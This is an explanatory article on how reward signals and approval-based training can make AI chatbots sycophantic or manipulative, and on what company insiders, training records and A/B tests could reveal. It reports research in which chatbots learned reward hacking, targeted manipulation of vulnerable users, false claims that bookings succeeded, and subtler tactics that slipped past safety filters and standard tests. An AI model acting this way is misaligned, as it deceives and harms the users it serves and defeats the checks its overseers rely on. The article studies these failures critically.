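# What employees of AI companies can reveal about chatbots that manipulate their users

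## Why satisfied users do not report manipulation

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for schoolwork and programming but also for advice about money, health and relationships. Companies shape their chatbots' behaviour partly by measuring which replies people like. This makes the chatbots pleasant to use, but it also allows an unusual kind of consumer harm, in which a chatbot misleads people in ways they enjoy. People rarely complain about a product they enjoy, so much of the evidence of this harm may be in company records that only staff can read.

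An *insider* is a current or former employee or contractor who has had access to a company's unpublished records. A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. The way companies train chatbots helps explain why insiders' knowledge matters here.

### Training on approval

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that a company trains on a large amount of text until it can continue any passage plausibly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further steps that turn the model into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training system gives each one a score, called a *reward signal*. OpenAI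 updates the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The scores come from several sources. OpenAI scores answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight given to each score strongly affects how the finished chatbot behaves. Many companies also use a preference model. As *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, explains, people judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as a reward signal. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply can also be used in training.

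This process can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one. Suppose that one answer points out a flaw in a user's plan and another praises the plan, and that people prefer the praise slightly more often. Training then turns that small preference into a general habit of praise. The problem is worse because most preference data, as Sharma and colleagues point out, capture what people want in the short term. A person who rates advice a minute after reading it cannot yet know how it will turn out. When OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 for excessive flattery, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

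Experiments can test how far users' approval of a chatbot diverges from their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Roughly half of the chatbots treated the user's conduct as justified, and the rest treated it as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers higher in quality, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

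This experiment had no neutral chatbot, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of being scolded. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included one. It compared four versions of the same model: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to agree gently, one told to agree almost always, and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on a standard test of truthfulness, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 percent, and the most agreeable version 8.7 percent. About 400 people then used these versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

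But the openly flattering versions did not earn better ratings than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on one benchmark. Users seem to penalise candour more reliably than they reward extra flattery, at least on tasks like these. Naveed and Fain also detected no difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails, so a chatbot that gives way under pressure does not harm everyone who uses it. Still, the ratings could not identify the more accurate assistant.

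### Sycophancy, manipulation and usefulness

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A chatbot can be sycophantic even when it disagrees with the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts them but tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues use nearly the same example, and they found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

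*User manipulation* means changing what users believe, feel or do by working on their weaknesses instead of their judgment. Nobody at the company has to intend it, since a reward signal can produce the effect without anyone having planned it. Manipulation overlaps with sycophancy, but a compliment that leaves the user's beliefs and plans unchanged is only sycophantic. The compliment becomes manipulative when it uses the person's wish to feel clever to keep them from properly judging a doubtful decision.

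The usual measurements look alike whether people come back to a chatbot because it helps them or because it manipulates them. A *return rate* is the share of users who come back within a set period. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is surely often true. Someone who debugs a spreadsheet with a chatbot on Monday and returns with another on Tuesday has probably received good help. But the participants in the *Science* experiment who wanted to go back to the approving chatbot would also raise a return rate, and they had come away with a more flattering view of their own conduct.

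People's reasons for choosing a chatbot separate the two cases a little better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to report that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A count of returning users would have missed these reasons. Even the reasons do not show whether anyone was worse off, because feeling understood is itself a benefit that some people want from a conversation.

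### Why so few complaints arrive

Dana, an invented user, owns a small bakery and is thinking of spending her savings on a second shop. Two cafés have recently closed on the street where she wants to open it. The chatbot praises her instinct for the neighbourhood, calls the plan bold and helps her write to the landlord. She presses thumbs-up and returns most evenings to work on the details. When the shop fails a year later, she doesn't report the chatbot because she blames the rent.

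Dana has no complaint because she liked the conversations. She has not seen anyone else's, so she cannot tell whether the chatbot praises every plan in the same way. She also does not know that a different version might have asked why the cafés closed. Outsiders noticed the flattery of April 2025 partly because some of it was absurd. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". Praise for a plausible bakery would have attracted no attention.

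The same pattern appears in real conversations, in a more serious form. Sharma and colleagues used automated tools to find Claude conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs that the chatbot endorsed, and had sometimes acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Such cases were very rare. Most of these users kept their beliefs and expressed no regret, and they gave thumbs-up more often than users in general. Other users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then felt that the words were not their own. Many of them regretted it immediately, and ratings in these cases were well below average. Whether users are dissatisfied seems to depend on whether the harm reaches them quickly and in a form they can recognise. However, the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated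 a more candid reply.

Some evidence suggests that many users do not notice flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of their *Science* article, found that participants described the approving and the disapproving chatbot as objective or fair about equally often. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) likewise cites research in which users were unlikely to recognise sycophancy as it happened. However, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) points to experiments in which heavy agreement from a very friendly chatbot lowered trust, because people found it inauthentic or manipulative. Some users therefore recognise crude flattery, so subtler flattery is less likely to produce a complaint.

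As expected, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, has received few complaints about chatbots. It received 93 about ChatGPT in roughly a year, according to documents reported in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. Some of these complaints were about cancelled subscriptions or fake websites. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* later reported that an FTC database held about 200 complaints about all the major AI companies combined. These counts are poor measures of harm and could be too low or too high, since most users live outside the United States, few people think of writing to the FTC, and Gizmodo could not verify individual stories because of the agency's redactions.

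Who complained, and when, is more informative than the number of complaints. A mother in Utah complained on behalf of her son after failing to find a telephone number for the company. He was having a delusional breakdown, and by her account ChatGPT was advising him against taking his medication. A user in Florida complained of emotional manipulation only after deciding that a long spiritual and emotional experience with the chatbot had been artificial. Neither complaint came from a user who was still content with the chatbot, so manipulation may go unreported while the user is satisfied.

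### What an outsider lacks

A journalist or regulator who collected hundreds of such stories would still have no comparison group. Dana might have opened the shop whatever the chatbot wrote, and nobody can tell from her transcript. Academic researchers can build comparison groups with volunteers, as in the experiments above, but they study short conversations with versions of a chatbot that they have set up themselves. A company can compare versions of its real product with an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before it releases an update, and says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results could show whether a more flattering version changed behaviour, subject to the statistical limits of any such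 test. They could not show whether users made worse decisions unless the company had also measured that.

Outsiders also have no totals. A few alarming transcripts are compatible with a dozen cases worldwide or with a million. A company could narrow this down by analyzing conversations across its whole service to calculate a *prevalence figure*, an estimate of the share of users or conversations that show a given sign of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent showed possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Out of the 800 million weekly users that Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites from OpenAI's chief executive, those percentages come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

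Neither figure counts people whom ChatGPT harmed. Someone may arrive in a manic state for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and OpenAI warns that any system sensitive enough to find such rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024 and has argued that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. An insider could know of unreleased estimates, or of a different definition that would have produced a larger number.

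The remaining gap is what the company knew. A harmful version may reach the public because nobody foresaw the problem, or because managers heard a warning and went ahead, and outsiders cannot tell which happened. Testers' reports, internal messages and notes from the meeting where the release was approved could show them. After the April 2025 update, former US government technologists listed in a Georgetown Law brief the questions they could not answer from public sources: what OpenAI's internal research had found about sycophancy before the release, who had authorised the update, and how it had scored on the company's own safety measures. By then OpenAI had published two accounts of the episode and a list of remedies, but not the technical details outsiders would need to check whether it had carried out those remedies.

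## What reward signals show during training

A company can learn a good deal about a chatbot before the public uses it, because each training run produces records of the settings engineers chose, the scores answers received, and samples of the answers. An employee who can read these records can tell which kinds of answer the company rewarded, and sometimes which change made flattery score higher than candour.

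### How one number can favour flattery

A company that trains on several reward signals at once must decide how much each one counts. In the simplest arrangement, it adds a second signal to a main one:

R = R_primary + w × R_feedback

Here R is the total reward for an answer, R_primary is its score on the main signal, which might measure accuracy and helpfulness, and R_feedback is its score for pleasing users. Staff choose the weight w. At w = 0 users' approval has no effect, and the larger w is, the more approval counts.

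Suppose a training prompt describes a plan like that of Dana, the invented bakery owner, and the model writes two answers. The honest answer asks why the two cafés on the street closed, and scores 0.80 on the primary signal and 0.40 on user feedback. The flattering answer praises the plan, and scores 0.60 and 0.90. If user feedback has a weight of w = 0.2, the honest answer earns 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.88 and the flattering one earns 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.78, so training favours honesty. At w = 0.5, the honest answer earns 1.00 and the flattering one 1.05, so training favours flattery. The order flips at w = 0.4, which is the flattering answer's 0.20 deficit on the primary signal divided by its 0.50 lead on feedback.

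The tipping point varies between pairs of answers, so raising w turns a candid chatbot into a flatterer gradually, as the answer that users prefer gets the higher reward in more and more cases. OpenAI described such a shift when it said that a new thumbs-up signal, along with other changes, had weakened its primary reward signal before the flattering update of April 2025.

The training configuration, the file where engineers set the options for a run, shows the change from 0.2 to 0.5. Dana could not find it in her chat. Training only changes how likely each kind of answer is, so a model trained at 0.2 will still praise some plans and a model trained at 0.5 will still question some. She sees one answer, without its scores or the lower-scoring answer.

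An employee who knows how much weight the company gave to feedback also needs to know the scale on which it was scored. A weight of 0.05 on scores from 0 to 10 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on scores from 0 to 1. An employee who remembers only that "the feedback weight was 0.5" can therefore show very little. A comparison of two runs that used the same signals on the same scale, but with different weights, is much better evidence.

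### Real weights at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Meta, tested three versions of the Meta AI chatbot on real users. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to users' approval. The researchers measured approval by the heart emoji, which users attach to about one in a thousand replies. They trained a separate model on a million past replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and used its prediction as a reward signal.

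All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Unlike in the formula above, each signal had its own set of training prompts, but the weights still set how much each goal counted. Meta then gave the versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
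|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful as the weight rose. It also began to say goodbye at odd moments. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so past replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model learned this pattern and, at the highest weight, sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished talking. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

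Users would have had trouble noticing most of this. An increase of 28 percent means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The drop in helpfulness was easier to see from inside the company, because the researchers had a second reward model that scored it. That model had learned from the judgments of trained annotators, so its scores estimate quality and do not prove that users got worse help. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average prediction of hearts on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Staff at a company with a model that predicts hearts this well can estimate before release how much more users will like a new version.

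Han and colleagues also found that the heart signal sometimes penalised proper refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. Filtering the data helped only slightly, and they then relied on the safety signal to offset the penalty. They advised using the heart score for release decisions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Meta published all of this itself, which counts against assuming that companies always hide such trade-offs. But it removed the numbers from the chart comparing predicted with actual hearts, and employees with access to the original would still have them.

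### The main signal can be the problem

In the worked example, the primary signal favours the honest answer, but a real one may not. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a preference model trained on people's rankings of how engaging replies were. Signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to keep chatting, had a secondary role. A company could truthfully say that it gave user feedback no weight in such a system, and the system would still reward replies for holding people's attention.

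An insider therefore needs to know what the primary signal measures. One way to find out is to collect prompts where a user states a false belief, then compare the average reward for answers that endorse the belief with the average for answers that correct it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy on prompts of this kind and links a model's drift towards agreement to a gap in average reward. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's judgments.) An employee with access to the reward model could run this comparison in an afternoon, but users lack that access.

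Meta's team tried rewarding its characters directly for pleasing users but decided against it. Nie and colleagues report that people often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. The team still used the user signals, but only to help rank candidate answers for the training data.

Meta's twelfth version of its chatbot shows that a high reward score can be misleading. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored this version higher than the previous one 70.7 percent of the time, a larger share than for any successful version. On prompts from internal testing, the share was only 43.7 percent. When Meta released the version to some users, those who chatted with the characters did so about 3 percent less than users of the existing version. The chatbot had learned to exploit errors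 in the reward model, which raised its score without making real people like it more. Meta now treats a share above 65 percent as a warning sign. A leaked chart of sharply rising reward scores might therefore come from a failed attempt to please users.

### Who can see these records

The two Meta papers suggest what each group of workers could know. The researchers who run the training choose the weights, watch the scores and read samples of the answers. Annotators, many of whom may work for outside vendors, see much less. On the character project, they received a description of the character, the conversation so far and one or more possible replies, which they ranked, marked for faults or rewrote. They could testify about their instructions and the replies they saw, but they did not need to know the weights to do this work. Content specialists and user researchers tried each version through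 an internal interface, so they could have noticed a change in tone without knowing its cause.

A complete account may therefore need more than one person. A tester can report that the chatbot has started praising everything, and an engineer can say which setting changed that week. Either alone could easily be wrong about whether the setting caused the praise, since a company often changes several things in the same update.

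In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from a secure environment on site. This could make the company less dependent on its own staff to find problems. But assessors can test how a model behaves without examining the history of its reward weights, and they would need that history to explain a change in behaviour.

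News reports usually give even less detail. In December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* described a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Tangermann, writing about the *Journal*'s reporting in the Futurism article *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, says Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals". Altman also wanted OpenAI's models at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which users choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Tangermann takes this to mean that Altman wanted more engagement even if the models became more sycophantic.

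That reading is plausible, given what happened with the hearts at Meta, but the quoted phrase could also describe using signals from users to find and fix wrong answers. Deciding between these readings would require knowing which signals OpenAI added after the memo, how much weight it gave them, and whether its scores for accuracy and sycophancy changed. An employee on the training team could look this up.

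### When only a few users are vulnerable

The chatbots at Meta became cheerful and a little strange, but an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a darker result. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they tested what would happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on ratings from users whom the chatbot could win over by harmful means. They used language models to play the users, since an experiment on real people would have been unethical and expensive. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each of the repeated cycles, it talked with the simulated users, received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was trained on those ratings.

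The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble. In the first, users described a temptation such as drug use and wanted encouragement. In the second, users asked for advice on whether to do something harmful. In the third, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. In the fourth, users wanted to book a trip through a tool that always failed, and they could not see the failure.

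At first every simulated user gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views and falsely told people that their bookings had gone through. It did so because these answers got better ratings than honest ones.

The researchers then made the first setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. They gave a minority of users background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. The same happened when the two groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

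This makes manipulation hard to detect from outside. A reviewer who read a hundred random conversations with such a chatbot would expect to find about two bad ones, and might find none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did no better, because with 2 percent of users vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as it had before training.

Two safeguards also had limited success. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up to three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a company could have concluded that the problem was under control. The second was to have another AI model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying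 about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This tactic was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful. The researchers tried four filter designs, and none was consistently the best.

Williams and colleagues had more success detecting blatant cases, such as encouragement of drug use, by having an AI judge read the chatbot's answers to the kinds of prompt used in training. The judge often missed subtler cases. Only the company doing the training can easily make this check, because outsiders do not have the prompts.

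The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real training does. The researchers chose the settings and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they call their advice setting unrealistic. They saw the same pattern in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but all of these models are small by current standards.

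### When the chatbot cannot tell who is vulnerable

More recent work found that the harm can also spread to everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to give emotional support to simulated users, with the users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from none to half and kept the rest of the training the same. They tested each model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

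Before training, the model told about 34 percent of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training raised this figure by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to the share of validation-seekers, and hardly changed it when there were none. Asking the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong gave people at fault almost no protection. Unjustified approval rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who made no request.

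The trained models could still distinguish the two groups of posters as well as before, but they approved of everyone more often, including people who had done nothing wrong. The models had no information about which users wanted validation, so they raised their average reward by approving of all users more often.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model behaved much more like the one in the 2024 experiment. It approved of at least 96 percent of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users who were at fault. The two studies suggest that the form of the harm depends on what the chatbot can infer about its users. Real users rarely say that they want validation, but a long conversation or a stored memory of earlier ones may reveal it.

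This complicates the job of an insider who relies on the training configuration, because the reward formula stayed the same in these runs and the chatbot changed because different users supplied the reactions. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotional reward with a general rating of the dialogue, using instructions that did not mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half still increased unjustified approval by 13 points among people who asked for honesty, compared with 17 under the original reward. The rating model could see users' pleased reactions in the dialogue and probably rewarded whatever had caused them. A signal with a harmless name like "conversation quality" can therefore reward flattery too, and finding out what it encourages requires knowing whose reactions went into it.

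The usual tests of sycophancy and empathy again missed most of the change. The researchers also examined six models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. Five of them approved of people at fault more often than the original models did, even when those people asked for honesty. This comparison is weaker evidence because the released models differed from the originals in several ways. The researchers had predicted the effect in two models, but only one clearly showed it. The main experiment used simulated users and one type of question, and nobody has yet repeated it with real users.

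### From a reward to a harm

None of these records describes what happened to a person. The heart score at Meta predicts a tap on a screen, and bad advice could not harm the simulated users. If Dana's chatbot came from a run with w = 0.5, the configuration would show that the company had made praise more rewarding, but not that she would have received a different answer at 0.2 or that a franker answer would have saved her money.

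A high weight on approval would not prove manipulation either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how agreeable replies could lead people to share more about themselves, and how a chatbot could then exploit what they had shared. The paper presents this as a mechanism to test, because the studies it cites do not establish the whole sequence.

It is even harder to infer intention from a reward. Han and colleagues write that the choice of a user signal often begins with "vibes", and their team wanted a chatbot that people would enjoy. Engineers with that aim would probably give approval a high weight, but so would a manager who wanted to keep people talking whatever the consequences. The chatbot's own explanations don't help establish intention either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out private reasoning before it answered,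 it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Training records can give better evidence of what staff knew. Suppose a company released a model like Meta's most heart-seeking version after its researchers had seen the helpfulness score fall by 16 percent. The dated results would show that those researchers knew about the trade-off before the release, but not whether the managers who approved it had seen the same figures.

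## What A/B tests, return rates and conversation analyses show

Once users have a new version of a chatbot, the company can observe how people behave with it, which training records don't show. It can compare users of different versions in an A/B test and run software over stored conversations to look for signs of harm. An employee who can read both sets of results may know more about the chatbot's effects than any outsider, though the results cover only what someone at the company chose to measure.

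### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a computer randomly assigns each user to one of two groups, so large groups contain about the same mix of programmers, students and lonely people. The control group keeps the current version and the other group gets the update. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the update is the likely cause.

Staff also choose what to measure, ideally before they see any results. At Meta, Nie and colleagues ran an A/B test for every update to the company's AI characters and judged success mainly by what they call "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is the average share of periods in the test in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. A user who never engages during the test lowers breadth but is not counted in depth, so depth can rise simply because the least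 keen users have left.

When the test ends, staff compare the groups. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a retrained chatbot against the version then in use, with about 6,700 users in each group. With the new version, the share of users who came back was 2.15 percentage points higher after one day and 2.60 points higher after seven days. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large.

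Managers then decide how much each measure counts and whether to release the update. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li (2026) calls A/B experiments the decision standard for user engagement. Li, who works at Meta, draws on 27 experiments with one chatbot, which produced 489 comparisons between a candidate version and its control. Employees can look up the versions that lost, which the public normally doesn't see, and what the company gave up by rejecting them.

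### The analyst's two results

In a hypothetical A/B test, a company gives an update to 20,000 users and keeps another 20,000 on the old version as a control group. An analyst at the company finds that 61.2 percent of users with the update come back within a week, compared with 60.0 percent of the control group.

The analyst also uses a program called a classifier to flag chats in which the chatbot reinforces a delusion, for example by agreeing that strangers are sending the user coded messages. The classifier flags chats from 14 users in the control group and 24 in the update group.

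To judge whether chance could explain these gaps, she calculates a *z* score for each:

z = (p_B − p_A) / √( p(1 − p) × 2/n )

Here p_A and p_B are the shares in the control and update groups, p is the share in both groups together, and n is the number of users in each group. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because an update with no effect would produce a z that extreme only about 5 percent of the time.

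The return rates differ by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.49 points, so z is about 2.5. The shares of delusion-reinforcing chats are 0.07 and 0.12 percent, a difference of 0.05 points with a standard error of about 0.031 points, so z is only about 1.6.

| Users per group | Measure | Old version | Update | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Came back within a week | 60.0% | 61.2% | 2.5 |
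| 20,000 | Had delusion-reinforcing chats | 14 users | 24 users | 1.6 |
| 200,000 | Came back within a week | 60.0% | 61.2% | 7.8 |
| 200,000 | Had delusion-reinforcing chats | 140 users | 240 users | 5.1 |

In the smaller test, the return rate rose by 2 percent of its old value, and the rate of delusion-reinforcing chats rose by 71 percent. Only the first rise was statistically significant, so a manager who looks only for significant results will see a success and no harm. But the test was too small to show whether the update increased delusion-reinforcing chats. If the update raises their rate from 0.07 to 0.12 percent, a test with 20,000 users per group will miss the rise about six times in ten. The company would need about 60,000 users per group to detect it four times in five.

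With 200,000 users per group and the same rates, the harm is beyond reasonable doubt. But someone has to run the classifier to get the counts of 140 and 240. Without it, the larger test would only make the company more confident that people like the update.

For a service with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a rise of 0.05 percentage points would mean 400,000 more people affected, if the users in the test resemble everyone else and the effect lasts. The smaller test would not be enough to support that figure, because its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 80,000 fewer affected users to about 880,000 more. With that evidence, the analyst could fairly ask for a larger test before release, but she could not tell a journalist that the update would harm 400,000 people.

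She would also have to say how many other measures she had looked at. A company that tracks 20 unrelated measures should expect about one of them to look statistically significant even when an update changes nothing. A leaked screenshot of one alarming result, or one reassuring result in a company's announcement, therefore means little without the other results.

Percentage changes can also be ambiguous. Nie and colleagues report "lift", the percentage change relative to the control group, so the analyst's rise of 1.2 percentage points would be a lift of 2 percent. A former employee who remembers that "return went up two percent" might mean a rise from 60 to 61.2 percent or from 60 to 62 percent.

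### Why people come back

In the smaller test, about 240 more users came back with the update than with the old version. The return rate doesn't show whether they came back because the chatbot had become better at fixing spreadsheets or because it had started agreeing with everything they wrote.

OpenAI has said that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. But return rates can change even when time spent does not. In the test with 6,700 users per group, more people came back at every interval recorded, while active minutes per user stayed the same. The new version might have helped people more efficiently, or it might have given them a stronger habit of checking in. In either case, a company could truthfully say that its users were spending no more time with the chatbot.

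Other measures could help tell these cases apart. The company could ask users some weeks later whether the advice worked and whether they were glad they took it. It could check whether returning users bring new tasks or keep seeking reassurance about the same one. It could also break down the return rate by how much people used the chatbot before, since an increase among those who already spent hours a day with it is more worrying than one among occasional users.

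Some signs of dependence are visible in the chats. Sharma and colleagues found users who were distressed about message limits, dismissed friends or therapists as inadequate, or kept coming back after saying they would decide things for themselves. If an update made both the return rate and these signs increase, the case that it increased dependence would be much stronger. The case would be weaker if the signs stayed level and more users reported finishing what they had set out to do.

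None of these measures is enough by itself. A disabled person may rely on a chatbot every day and be better off for it. A survey after a month would miss the harm to Dana, the bakery owner, whose second shop fails after a year. The company could keep a small group of users on the old version for many months to look for slower effects, but those users would also miss the improvements.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

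OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used several such measures in two linked studies. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined existing ChatGPT users, particularly those who talked with it aloud in Advanced Voice Mode. It compared power users, who had ranked among the voice mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random sample of the mode's other users.

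A short survey in November 2024 received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in each group did. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so the answers may not represent those who did.

The researchers also ran about 36 million automated checks on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading the chats. Their 25 classifiers looked for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. The researchers then examined about 6,000 power users who mostly wrote in English. For most classifiers, the sign appeared rarely or never among most of these users. An average across all users would have hidden the top tenth, for whom the signs appeared regularly, including a few people for whom they appeared in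 more than half of their conversations.

Some heavy users had more emotional conversations as the months went by, and others had fewer. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot had caused the increases or whether something had happened in those people's lives, because OpenAI had not randomly assigned the users in this data to different conditions.

The team also ran a trial, using volunteers because they believed people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. This protects users, but it makes loneliness harder to study than return rates. A company can give a more flattering chatbot to thousands of people in a routine A/B test and count how many return, without telling them. To learn whether the chatbot makes them lonelier, the company would need their consent, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

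*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. The team recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial, which required using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

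People who used the chatbot longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Heavier use was also associated with a greater decline in socialising (−0.22), which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between people. The chatbot may have displaced some human contact, but people whose social lives were already shrinking may also have turned to it more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' state at the start, which helps, but could not adjust for everything that happened during the month.

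People randomly assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. More surprisingly, for a given amount of use, people with either voice reported less loneliness and less dependence than people with text. These advantages shrank among heavier users, and those with the neutral voice then socialised less and reported more problematic use than those with text. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) simplify these results in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, by saying that voice mode made no difference. Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison, because the voice itself led people to talk longer. Still, the trial does not support the idea that a more engaging chatbot must leave its users worse off.

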